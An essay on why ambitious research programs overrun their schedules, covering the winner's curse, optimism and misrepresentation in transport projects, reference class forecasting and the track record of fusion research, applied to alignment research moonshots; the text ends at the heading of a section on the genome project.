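People seldom devote years to research they consider hopeless, so the founders of a program are mostly people who think it tractable. Suppose 100 neuroscientists each honestly estimate how long it would take to emulate a mouse brain, and the true answer is 20 years. Their estimates scatter evenly around the truth, with about two-thirds between 12 and 33 years. If only those who expect to finish within 12 years start a lab, about 15 will, and a typical founder will expect to need about 10 years. An outsider who surveys the founders will find that they all expect to finish within 12 years, and may mistake this agreement for confirmation because the survey leaves out the other 85 neuroscientists, who are working on something else.

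The same thing can happen when one person chooses between projects. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that someone who tries to pick the action most likely to succeed is more likely to choose one whose chances they overestimated than one they underestimated. Even someone who reasons well can therefore end up too optimistic about the work they chose. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, suspects that optimists are also more likely to become project managers and lobbyists, but says nobody knows how much optimism contributes to overruns.

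Founders may also be right. A neuroscientist might expect to finish in 10 years because she has invented a faster microscope that the 85 who stayed away don't know about. To find out, someone could tell some of the 85 about the microscope and ask them again how long the work would take.

### The shortest of ten honest estimates

Selection also happens when a funder picks from a list. An option chosen for its good estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate was unbiased. This is called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyzes the version that affects anyone who ranks options by their estimated value.

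Suppose ten programs each need exactly 10 years. Each team makes an honest estimate that is as likely to be too long as too short, and as likely to be double the truth as half of it. In mathematical terms, the natural logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of the estimates will then fall between 6 and 16.5 years. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the center, so the shortest estimate is typically about

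10 × e^(−1.54 × 0.5) ≈ 4.6 years.

A funder who picks that program will see an overrun ratio of about 2.2, although no team was biased. The shortest estimate will be too short unless all ten teams happened to guess too long, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. Comparing more programs makes the problem worse:

| Programs compared | Typical shortest estimate | Resulting overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
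| 1 | 10 years | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 years | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 2.2 |
| 30 | 3.6 years | 2.8 |

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a decision can be sound even when the estimate attached to it is too optimistic. The funder may therefore have chosen well, but it would be a mistake to budget for the estimated 4.6 years.

The remedy, which *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from Smith and Winkler, is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation before choosing. In practice this moves extreme estimates toward the average. For durations with errors like those above, the formula is

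corrected duration = average × (estimate / average)^w,

where w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between programs (in logarithms, the variance of the true durations divided by that variance plus the variance of the errors). If the programs all need the same time, w is 0 and the 4.6 years become 10. If true durations vary as much as the errors do, w is 0.5 and the corrected figure is 6.8 years. If they vary twice as much, w is 0.8 and the figure is 5.4.

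The correction can also change which program looks fastest. Suppose the average is 10 years and the true durations have a spread of 0.5 on a log scale. One team estimates 6 years from a careful plan, with an error of 0.2 on the same scale, and another estimates 5 years from a rough guess, with an error of 0.8. The corrected estimates are 6.4 years for the first team and 8.2 years for the second.

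Funders can roughly gauge w by having two groups estimate the same program independently. If those two estimates differ as much as estimates for different programs do, w is close to zero and the ranking means very little. If all ten teams suffer from the planning fallacy, or consist of founders like the 15 neuroscientists, the average is also too short, and adjusting an estimate toward it removes only part of the error. The record of past projects is a better starting point than this average.

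People can be subject to the winner's curse even if they never compare projects themselves. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, note that a project the public has heard of has usually survived a long screening, in which promising early estimates helped it and worse ones eliminated its rivals. Someone who reads about a single moonshot in a newspaper may be seeing the one with the most promising early estimates out of thirty.

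### Cost estimates in transport: errors or lies?

Strategic misrepresentation means knowingly understating time or cost to get a project approved. The best-known evidence for it comes from transport and concerns costs, not schedules. Martin Wachs, who studied American transit planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners about forecasts that had proved badly wrong. Many told him they had to "cook" the numbers to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated cost and raised its expected ridership to please an elected official who wanted the project started. Wachs studied only a few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

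Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, looked for the same pattern in 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

They concluded by elimination that the main cause was lying. Honest technical errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but these errors went mostly in one direction and had not shrunk in 70 years. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because a whole profession should have learned from decades of overruns. That left economic and political motives. A low estimate helps a project get approved, and forecasters face little penalty when it proves wrong. They did not claim final proof and called for interviews like Wachs's on a much larger scale.

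The elimination doesn't work, because honest errors average out to zero only across all the projects proposed. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed this with 461 road and rail proposals that competed for places in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the proposals' stated costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors to simulate estimates, and picked the 100 proposals with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 50%, the chosen projects cost about 30% more than estimated, close to the 28% in the real data. Tougher competition increased the overrun. When only one proposal in ten was chosen, it was almost 40%, even with a smaller standard deviation of 40%.

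The simulation shows that overruns of this size don't prove lying, but nobody knows whether real errors are as large as the simulated ones, so selection may not have caused the overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau also say there is substantial evidence that deception occurs.

The argument from learning is also weak. People who explain away their past delays, as Buehler's late students did, can stay optimistic for a long time. A government that always builds whatever looks cheapest will keep getting overruns even if its estimators are experienced. According to Eliasson, Flyvbjerg's own later papers name optimism as the main cause of overruns.

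Incentives and selection both predict the difference between rail and roads, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail promoters have more to gain from a low estimate, because rail projects more often need to win a vote or a competitive grant, whereas a formula distributes most American highway money. But more competition also makes the winner's curse worse, and that is a selection effect.

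The Swedish Transport Administration has little motive to understate its estimates. Eliasson, who works partly for the agency, points out that its budget doesn't depend on its estimates for individual projects. Yet those estimates rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to build. Local politicians and businesses may have pushed some of the early estimates down, but the estimates could have been too low without the agency lying.

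Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked the 2002 study's methods and called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They stressed that planners deliberately change projects during design, so the early estimate and the final cost may describe different projects. A follow-up by Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, made a similar complaint about the data used to support the planning fallacy.

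Flyvbjerg and colleagues had anticipated the point about changing projects and tried to answer it. Their example was a light rail line in Los Angeles, where planners later added safer crossings, better sidewalks and fences. They argued that promoters often leave such things out at first to make a project look cheap, and that the fair comparison is between the final cost and the estimate people had when they decided to build.

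The size of a measured overrun depends on which estimate the final cost is compared with. Eliasson compared the final costs of 276 Swedish projects with the estimates at the government's last go-ahead decision, and found an average overrun of only 4%. Someone could truthfully report either that Swedish planners are accurate or that their early figures are far too low. Eliasson thinks the early figures matter more, because the government hardly ever cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the decision is effectively made years before the official one.

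For moonshots, measuring against a fixed maturity milestone settles most of this dispute. If an emulation team discovers in year 6 that it must also map how cells release certain chemicals, the extra time counts as overrun, because the goal is still to emulate the same brain. The funder has to wait longer for that result even if the team was honest.

Overruns aren't universal either. Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck (2012), in *Planning for the planning fallacy*, analyzed two datasets covering about 4,000 American and British projects. Nearly every project in one dataset went over budget, while the other showed little or no bias in cost or duration estimates. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that a team with a good record will overrun.

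### Whether underestimating helps good projects start

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967) that underestimating difficulties can be a good thing, an idea he called the Hiding Hand. In his account, people take on a project because they can't see how hard it will be, and once committed they solve problems they would never have volunteered to face. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (Flyvbjerg and Sunstein, 2015) notes that this closely resembles the planning fallacy, except that Hirschman thought the ignorance was "providential".

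Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accepts that this sometimes happens, and that a project's unexpected benefits can outweigh its extra costs. But he objects to Hirschman's claim that it is typical. He argues that capital investment projects normally have higher costs and lower benefits than expected. A low estimate can also do unseen harm by helping a project displace a better one that was budgeted honestly.

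Hirschman's idea is more plausible for research than for railways, since a failed theory can lead to an unexpected discovery. But a moonshot that overruns by 20 years may deliver its result too late for the people who needed it. The Hiding Hand is an argument for starting difficult projects, but it gives no reason to believe their schedules, because it only works if those schedules are too short.

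### Dates that come from a deadline

Some teams set their schedules by working backward from the date when someone needs the result. Suppose a team starts in 2027 and believes its method will be useless after 2033. It allows two years for theory, two for a prototype and two for testing. The team has divided up the time available without estimating how long the work will take, though the figures look like estimates. If it had believed it had until 2039, it might have allowed four years for theory.

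This is honest if the team says what it is doing. A funder can learn from such a plan how fast the work would have to go, and may decide that it can't go that fast. But quoting the date as a forecast is misleading. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, reproduces a 2023 roadmap that contains both sorts of date. In the roadmap's fastest scenario, AI companies commit to a provable-safety plan in late 2024 or 2025, but the plan needs them to do so by 2028.

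Phrases such as "no later than" are one sign that a schedule was derived from a deadline. Another is a date that moves when people revise their forecasts of AI progress, even though nothing has changed in the research. A date that does not change when the budget is halved or the milestone becomes harder is also suspicious. The simplest test is to ask the team when it would finish if the result were needed five years later. If its estimate also moves five years later, the date came from the deadline.

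Deadlines can speed up work, as they did for Buehler's students, but they can also push a team toward a simpler method or a narrower goal. If a schedule was derived from a deadline, its overrun ratio is a poor guide to other projects, because it partly reflects how urgently people wanted the result.

### Which of these apply to alignment research

Every alignment moonshot probably selects for optimists, but the effect may be weaker than in ordinary science. Some people join a program even though they expect it to fail, because they think the alternatives are worse. They don't need to believe the work will be quick, so they may give a fairly honest schedule.

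The winner's curse shortens schedules only if early dates help a program get chosen. A funder who cares mainly about whether an idea is sound will end up with inflated estimates of its chance of success instead. But funders who expect transformative AI soon have a strong reason to prefer fast programs, and their choices will favor the teams that most underestimated how long their work would take. Estimates for new science are also very noisy, which makes the curse worse unless the programs' true durations vary even more than the errors.

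People have incentives to misrepresent schedules in both directions. A program that competes for a large public grant, as the Human Brain Project did in Europe, has the same reason to promise early results as a city that wants a railway. A company that wants to keep building more capable AI could gain from claiming that safety research will soon catch up. But a researcher who wants governments to slow AI down has a reason to say that the safety work will take decades, and so does one who argues that the field needs far more people. Sympathizers can also acknowledge a plan's problems. The plan behind the 2023 roadmap came from a researcher known as Davidad. Kolly and Segerie explain it sympathetically but warn that it is expensive, has many parts that must all work, and depends on agreement between rival companies.

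Alignment research has no counterpart to Wachs's interviews, so the incentives are only a reason to ask questions about a schedule, and a missed date is not evidence that a researcher lied.

### Questions that help tell the causes apart

Eliasson argues that the cause of an overrun hardly matters, because the remedy is always to reconsider the project when the estimates get worse and cancel it if necessary. That is good advice for someone who controls the funding, but a forecaster needs to know the cause, because each one requires a different correction. The questions below can help identify it, although none of the answers is conclusive.

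| Question | What the answer may reveal |
|---|---|
| How long did your last few projects take, compared with their first schedules? | Regular overruns suggest ordinary optimism |
| Who considered joining and decided not to, and what date would they give? | Much later dates suggest that the founders are a selected group |
| How many programs did we compare, and did an early date help this one win? | Many rivals and a "yes" suggest the winner's curse |
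| What date do your internal plans and staff contracts assume? | A later date than the public one suggests tactics |
| When would you finish if the result were needed five years later? | A date that moves with the need suggests a deadline-derived schedule |

Funders have to ask themselves the third question, and they can answer it better if they keep the schedules of the programs they rejected. Some of those programs may go ahead with other money. If they finish on time or early while the funder's own choices run late, the winner's curse is the likely cause. If both groups are equally late, the teams probably share the same optimism. If all the applicants, including those who lose, promise earlier dates when competition for grants is tougher, tactics are more likely, because choosing a winner can't change what the losers wrote.

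A funder who suspects teams of deliberately shortening their schedules might announce that it will multiply every schedule by a fixed factor. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues warn that contractors who know their estimates will be raised by 25% can game this rule by underestimating by 20%. The funder can remove more of the temptation to underestimate by sincerely telling teams that a later date won't count against them.

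A funder can also correct the same error twice. Past projects were often selected because their estimates looked good, so their overrun ratios already include some of the winner's curse. A funder who raises a 4.6-year estimate to 6.8 years to correct for selection, then doubles it because similar projects took twice as long as planned, may end up with a date that is too late.

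## Building an estimate from the record of large projects

Forecasters can seldom tell how much of a short schedule comes from optimism, selection or tactics. Reference class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a correction, doesn't require them to. If similar projects took 40% longer than planned, that overrun already reflects all three causes, and a new project with the same biases needs the same correction.

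### The procedure

The forecaster first chooses a class of similar past projects. According to the *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), a study for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric dam, 20 to 30 projects are usually enough to start. The forecaster then calculates each project's overrun ratio and sorts the ratios from smallest to largest. In a class of 200 projects, the 100th ratio is the correction for a P50 and the 160th for a P80. Multiplying the new project's planned duration by these two ratios gives its P50 and P80 durations.

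Analysts can use the same method for costs. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, recommends ranking comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive. Only one such project in ten will cost more than the road 90% of the way up the ranking.

The forecaster doesn't have to predict what will go wrong. If a strike delayed one past project and a flood delayed another, the ratios of actual to planned duration include both delays, even though neither planner would have listed them.

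The remaining step is to decide where the new project belongs in the distribution. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) assumes at first that it will do no better or worse than the others, and warns that adjustments can bring the bias back unless there is strong evidence for them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) lets planners guess their project's position, then moves it toward the class average because the guess is probably optimistic.

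Suppose the average overrun in a class of projects is 50% and a team expects only 10%. If such guesses have had a correlation of 0.2 with actual overruns, the forecaster should move the estimate roughly a fifth of the way from 50% towards 10%, to 50 − 0.2 × 40 = 42%. Too few moonshots have finished to calculate this correlation, so a team's belief that it is unusually good should change the forecast very little.

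### Flyvbjerg's 16,000 projects

Flyvbjerg has collected the outcomes of about 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to *How big energy projects get done*, a post on an investment forum. Dan Gardner, his co-author on the book *How Big Things Get Done*, told Mind Tools (2023) that just under half came in on budget and about 8.5% were both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*.

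A planner can't use these shares to correct a schedule, because a project that finished a week late counts the same as one that finished 20 years late. The planner also can't tell from them how many projects were on time regardless of cost.

Overruns vary widely by type of project. Lewis Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns* reproduces the book's table of average cost overruns, which range from 1% for solar power to 238% for nuclear storage. One plausible reason is that a solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, whereas a nuclear waste store, which a moonshot resembles more closely, is often the first of its kind in its country.

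A few extreme projects can dominate such averages. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2018) reports median cost overruns of only 40% for high-level waste and 73% for less radioactive waste, based on 11 projects of each kind. Information technology (IT) projects have a median cost overrun of zero, but their average overrun is 42% even after excluding the most extreme 5% of projects at each end.

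The IT figures come from the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, which Flyvbjerg's consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, prepared from the same database and official British data. According to the UK government's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*, the reviewers couldn't replicate the analysis because the data are confidential.

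### Delays are usually smaller than the famous cost overruns

The 238% for nuclear storage and the 1% for solar power are cost figures, as are the corrections for British transport planners in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004). Schedule data exist for fewer projects. The table combines the UK transport figures with those of Budzier and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives the overruns that 50% and 80% of projects stayed within.

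| Type of project | Cost overrun, P50 and P80 | Schedule overrun, P50 and P80 | Projects with schedule data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 19%, 60% | 20%, 61% | 133 |
| Roads | 16%, 47% | 11%, 57% | 340 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 20%, 62% | 4%, 40% | 54 |
| Buildings | 13%, 84% | 5%, 68% | 112 |
| IT | 0%, 50% | 0%, 58% | 1,318 |
| Nuclear power and storage | 67%, 202% | 40%, 104% | 200 |

For nuclear projects, the P80 cost overrun is almost twice the P80 delay. Budzier and colleagues call the link between cost overruns and delays strong, but the correlation is 0.39, so cost overruns account for only about 15% of the variation in delays. Multiplying a moonshot's schedule by 3.38 because nuclear storage costs 238% more than planned is therefore a mistake, since the 238% measures cost overruns rather than delays.

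### The UK Treasury's allowances for delay

British departments must lengthen their estimates of project duration to allow for optimism. *The Green Book* tells them to base the adjustment on their own past errors if they have records, and otherwise on the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. These percentages come from a 2002 study of large public projects by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald.

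| Type of project | Upper allowance for delay | Lower allowance for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 1% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 3% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 2% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 10% |

The upper allowance is the average overrun of past projects, measured from an early business case. Planners start with it and may reduce it toward the lower allowance as they deal with the causes of delay. In the Treasury's example, the builders of a specialist hospital plan to take 28 months. The 39% allowance raises this to 38.9 months. After they deal with about a quarter of the risks, the estimate falls to 36.3 months.

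The equipment and development category includes software development and "leading edge projects", so it is the closest to a moonshot. Its upper allowance extends a promised 10 years to 15.4. But this is an average, not a P50 or P80, and the Treasury warns that projects at an earlier stage may need more. The lower allowance would give 11 years, but it doesn't suit a program that still needs new science, because the main risks remain.

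### Correcting a promise of 10 years

If a moonshot's leaders promise to reach their maturity milestone in 10 years, a forecaster can apply the full distribution of schedule overruns that Budzier and colleagues provide. They were assessing a planned Swiss repository for nuclear waste, which, like a moonshot, had few close precedents. Only 23 completed waste stores had usable schedule data, so they added 177 nuclear power stations.

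| Certainty of finishing | Schedule overrun | Corrected duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10 years |
| 20% | 20% | 12 years |
| 50% (P50) | 40% | 14 years |
| 80% (P80) | 104% | 20.4 years |
| 90% | 145% | 24.5 years |
| 95% | 163% | 26.3 years |

If the program is as prone to delay as these nuclear projects were, it has a 50% chance of finishing within 14 years (P50) and an 80% chance of finishing within about 20 (P80). Fewer than one in ten of those projects finished by the planned date. The worst took 23 times as long as planned, which for this program would be 230 years.

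The P50 is imprecise. Raising the certainty from 50% to 55% increases the overrun from 40% to 60%, so a slightly different set of power stations could have produced a P50 of 15 or 16 years. The organization that commissioned the study had also called for a larger safety margin in the repository's budget, although this doesn't show that the data are wrong.

### Whether the method improves forecasts

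The best test compares forecasts with outcomes that the forecasters didn't use to make them. Bayram and Al-Jibouri did this for the costs of 420 buildings in Turkey, according to a review of the method in the UK government's transport report. They calculated the correction from three-quarters of the buildings and tested it on the rest, where it predicted costs better than the conventional estimates. The advantage was greatest early in a project. Once the design was finished, other statistical methods did better.

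There is less evidence about time. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared the method with two common alternatives on 56 construction projects. One alternative simulates a project many times with random delays, and the other extrapolates from the project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time. For cost, it was most accurate when it used only projects from the same company. The closest reference classes available for moonshots are much less similar, so forecasts for them may be less accurate.

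Other results are mixed. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches?*, studied Australian road projects whose planners combined reference classes with a fixed safety margin. The cost estimates compared well with the historical record. A method that models each component's risk separately was more accurate, but on water projects rather than roads. Walczak and Majchrzak studied 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that reference class forecasting suits only large projects in uniform groups.

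The review also counts two studies of British offshore wind farms as support, because adding about 30% to the schedule made projects more likely to finish on time. A later deadline is always easier to meet, so this result doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. Oxford Global Projects wrote the review and sells such forecasts, but it acknowledges that the method outperforms others only when the class is large and similar enough.

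The most relevant result for new science may come from a study of political forecasting. Chang and colleagues studied 399 political forecasters and trained some of them to reason about probabilities and use comparison classes. The trained forecasters were more accurate than the others, and using comparison classes and past frequencies helped most. The outside view can therefore help with questions that have no ready-made database, although political questions usually have much nearer deadlines than a moonshot.

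### One program, several classes

Any project belongs to many classes, and the choice of class can affect the estimate more than the calculation does. For example, a 10-year British program to build software that proves AI systems safe is an IT project, a British IT project and, in the Treasury's terms, a development project. It also resembles nuclear construction, since both are long, expensive and largely about preventing rare disasters.

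| Class | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| International IT, 1,318 projects | 10 years | 15.8 years |
| Nuclear power and storage, 200 projects | 14 years | 20.4 years |
| British IT, 36 projects | 15.1 years | 24 years |

The same published report can support very different estimates, even when the arithmetic is correct. The program's leaders could choose the international IT class and report an even chance of finishing on time, while a critic could choose the British one and expect the program to finish five years late.

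British IT is the closer match, but it has only 36 projects, of which about seven exceeded the P80, so a few more disasters or successes would change its figures noticeably. The international class gives much steadier figures, but it probably contains many short, routine projects that are a poor guide to a decade of research.

Statistical tests can help only a little in deciding which types of project to group together. Budzier and colleagues combined waste stores with power stations because they found no significant difference between their overruns. But their schedule data covered only 14 stores for high-level waste and nine for other waste, so the test would probably have detected only a large difference. Schedule overruns for underground mines also looked similar, but the team left the mines out because their cost overruns differed and the team wanted to keep the same classes for cost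 and schedule.

The best protection is to choose the classes before looking at their overruns, and to publish the result for each. I would give the nuclear and British IT classes more weight than the international one for this program, because a moonshot is a large one-off project. That is a judgment, and readers who disagree can see from the table how much the weighting changes the estimate.

### Different starting points and missing projects

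The nuclear overruns are measured from the final decision to build, when the engineers already had a design. A moonshot's leaders usually make their promise much earlier, when they may not know which approach will work. The Swiss repository had the same problem, because Budzier and colleagues applied their cost corrections to a 2016 estimate, although the final decision to build was not due until 2031.

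The UK government's transport report includes separate corrections for earlier project stages, but they are weak evidence that early schedules for untried research need only a slightly larger correction. For rail, roads, buildings, and bridges and tunnels, the P50 delay is the same at every stage, while the P80 is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline stage than at final approval. The same increase is unlikely to occur in four kinds of project by chance, so the analysts probably applied one general adjustment to all of them.

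Abandoned projects are a separate problem, because Flyvbjerg's database includes only completed ones. Budzier and colleagues studied 77 waste stores, including Yucca Mountain, an American nuclear waste repository that never opened, but they had schedule overrun data for only 23.

Leaving out failures makes the correction too small. Suppose one nuclear project in ten was abandoned and the rest had the overruns above. Half of all the projects started then equals about 56% (50 / 90) of the finished ones, which raises the P50 for the 10-year promise from 14 years to 16. The P80 rises from about 20 years to 24. Moonshots probably fail more often than that, which would make both estimates longer.

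### What construction can reveal about research

The most serious objection is that builders repeat known methods, while researchers may find that no method exists. Tunnelers who hit hard rock can bring in a stronger drill. But if brain emulation researchers discover that they can't infer the strength of a connection from its structure, they may have to invent another way to measure it, and nobody can predict how long that will take.

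Even the Treasury's category for non-standard buildings, which includes specialist hospitals and high-technology facilities, doesn't capture this risk. The degree of innovation accounted for only 8% of these projects' delays, compared with 22% for inadequate business cases. The builders were mostly combining existing technology in unusual ways.

Construction overruns may still set a lower limit on the correction, even though the objection shows that they can't predict how long research will take. Research programs also have optimistic leaders, slow hiring, interrupted funding and parts that don't fit together. If research programs have all the usual causes of delay and also need discoveries no one has made yet, their overruns should be at least as large as those of comparable construction projects.

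This argument could fail, because research avoids some of the problems of construction. In the Treasury's data, contracts, contractors, disputes, site conditions and permits caused about a quarter of the delay to non-standard buildings. If these causes mattered as much for nuclear projects and a moonshot avoided them all, the P50 overrun would fall from 40% to about 30%, and the program would have a P50 of 13 years instead of 14. A researcher can also have a lucky insight that removes years of work, which rarely happens in construction. But failed approaches can add far more time than such insights save.

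The lower limit also depends on the reference class. The international IT figures alone give no correction at the P50 and a P80 of about 16 years. The nuclear figures give higher limits, with a P50 of about 14 years and a P80 of about 20, and I think they are the better comparison for a large program with no close precedent. A funder who plans on 14 years is still assuming that the unknown science will cause no more delay than building a nuclear power station to a finished design.

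## The record of fusion, genome and space programs

Fusion research, the Human Genome Project and big space programs are closer to alignment moonshots than construction projects are, because people promised completion dates for them before all the necessary technology existed, whereas builders already know how to do the work. Measured against those dates, their overrun ratios range from about 0.8 to almost 4.

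### Fusion power: five budgets, five dates

A fusion reactor would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In most designs, magnets hold the fuel as a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. The leading design is a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak.

The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out a route from existing experiments to a demonstration power station. It described five levels of effort and what each would achieve, because the planners knew that others would decide the budget.

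| Level of effort | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: basic research only | Perhaps never | None given |
| II: moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV: accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V: maximum | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Level II would have finished 12 years after level IV and still cost slightly more, because its running costs would have continued for longer.

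ERDA also allowed for surprises in the physics. At level III, the date could move from 1998 to 1995 if experiments went well, or to 2005 if they went badly. If a 1979 review found very poor results, the planners would reassess the whole approach in 1982, and they gave no date for that case.

The U.S. Congress' *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* kept the date but not the conditions, calling for a working demonstration plant before the end of the century. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* points out that the president signed the act just as the energy crisis was ending. The planned funding didn't come through. The table compares the level II budget with actual funding, using figures from OTA, a research office that then served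 Congress, and from the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1994, 1999). The last column adjusts for consumer prices.

| Fiscal year | Level II plan, 1978 dollars | Actual, dollars of that year | Actual, 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $573 million | $341 million | $196 million |
| 1994 | $689 million | $344 million | $151 million |
| 2000 | $855 million | $250 million | $95 million |

Funding fell from about a third of the level II budget to about a ninth. By 1990 American planners were aiming for 2020 instead, provided that Congress raised the budget to about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s. In 1994 Congress approved little more than half of that.

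Fifty years after the plan, nobody has built a demonstration reactor. The overrun ratio is therefore at least 1.7 against the level II date, 2.3 against level III and 3.6 against level V. But these ratios don't fairly measure the planners' optimism, because Congress never funded any of those levels. The plan's closest thing to a forecast for a budget below level II was that a reactor might never be built.

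Fusion researchers often blame the delay on money, and some evidence supports them. ERDA expected its next big tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, to start in mid-1981. It produced its first plasma in December 1982, taking only 1.3 times as long as planned. Fusion power in laboratories rose 100 million-fold over 20 years, to more than 10 megawatts in the mid-1990s, according to Nuclear News (2002). Congress then closed the test reactor to save money.

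Lack of funding may not fully explain fusion's delay. The United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and no other country has built a demonstration reactor either. The record-setting machines were designed to sustain their power for only a few seconds, whereas a power station has to run continuously. More money would have paid for machines that could address this problem, but nobody knows whether they would have worked on schedule, and a forecast that depends on funding can't be tested without it.

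### Fusion projects that had the money

ITER, a giant tokamak that 33 nations are building in France, is late despite having had far more money than American fusion research did in the 1990s. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. They moved the date to 2019, and then to 2025. In July 2024 the project dropped the "first plasma" milestone and published a new schedule.

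The new dates below come from ITER (2024). The ratios are measured from the 2016 plan, assuming the project meets its new schedule.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 2.0 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 1.2 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | 2035 | 2035 | 1.0 |
| Start of operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 1.2 |

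ITER's delay is nine years, four years or zero, depending on the milestone. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*, ITER objects to comparing the old and new plans directly, because the 2025 first plasma test would have used a current of 100 kiloamperes, while the 2034 operation is meant to reach 15 megaamperes, 150 times as much. The objection is fair, since the project's director general, in his presentation *The ITER Project* (Barabaschi, 2024), described the old first plasma as a brief test of "minimal scientific value". First plasma was therefore a poor milestone, and the tritium date is more informative. A 2010 plan had put tritium operation in 2027. Against that date, the ratio would be 29 / 17, or 1.7.

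The delay came mostly from problems with construction rather than physics. The French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in early 2022 over radiation shielding (Physics World, *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*). Barabaschi told journalists that the planning had been "too optimistic" about how hard it would be to make and assemble the parts (Science|Business, *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*).

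Barabaschi told Gizmodo that the project had openly acknowledged since October 2020 that it couldn't achieve first plasma in 2025, but 2025 remained the official date until the project published a replacement almost four years later. Workers are still assembling the machine, so the new dates of 2034 and 2039 are also forecasts.

At the National Ignition Facility in California, the science caused the delay. The facility fires 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. Its scientists aimed to achieve ignition, which means getting more energy from the fusion than the lasers deliver to the target, by the end of September 2012. Simulations had suggested they could do it, but the real capsules collapsed unevenly and their shells mixed with the fuel. They missed the goal and spent another decade improving the targets, the laser pulses and their understanding of the collapse. They achieved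 ignition on December 5, 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

Builders had finished the laser in March 2009, which left three and a half years to reach the goal. The scientists needed 13.7 years, or 3.9 times as long. Measured from the start of the ignition campaign in 2006, the work took about 2.5 times as long as planned. This may be the closest of these cases to a moonshot, since the equipment was complete and the funding continued, but the scientists still lacked knowledge. They eventually succeeded after a famous failure, so missing the date didn't prove that the goal was impossible. Ignition was still far from a working power station, because firing the lasers took about 300 megajoules of electricity, roughly 100 times what the fusion produced.

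Private companies have promised earlier dates than governments have. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded in 2018 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first aimed to produce net energy from its SPARC tokamak by 2025 and later moved the date to 2027. If it succeeds then, the ratio of actual to planned time will be 9 / 7, or 1.3. Helion, another American company, said in 2021 that its prototype would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it did not. In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Competition for investors favors optimistic schedules, and a company can show a working machine on time without reaching net energy.

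### The genome: early in 2003, late in 2022

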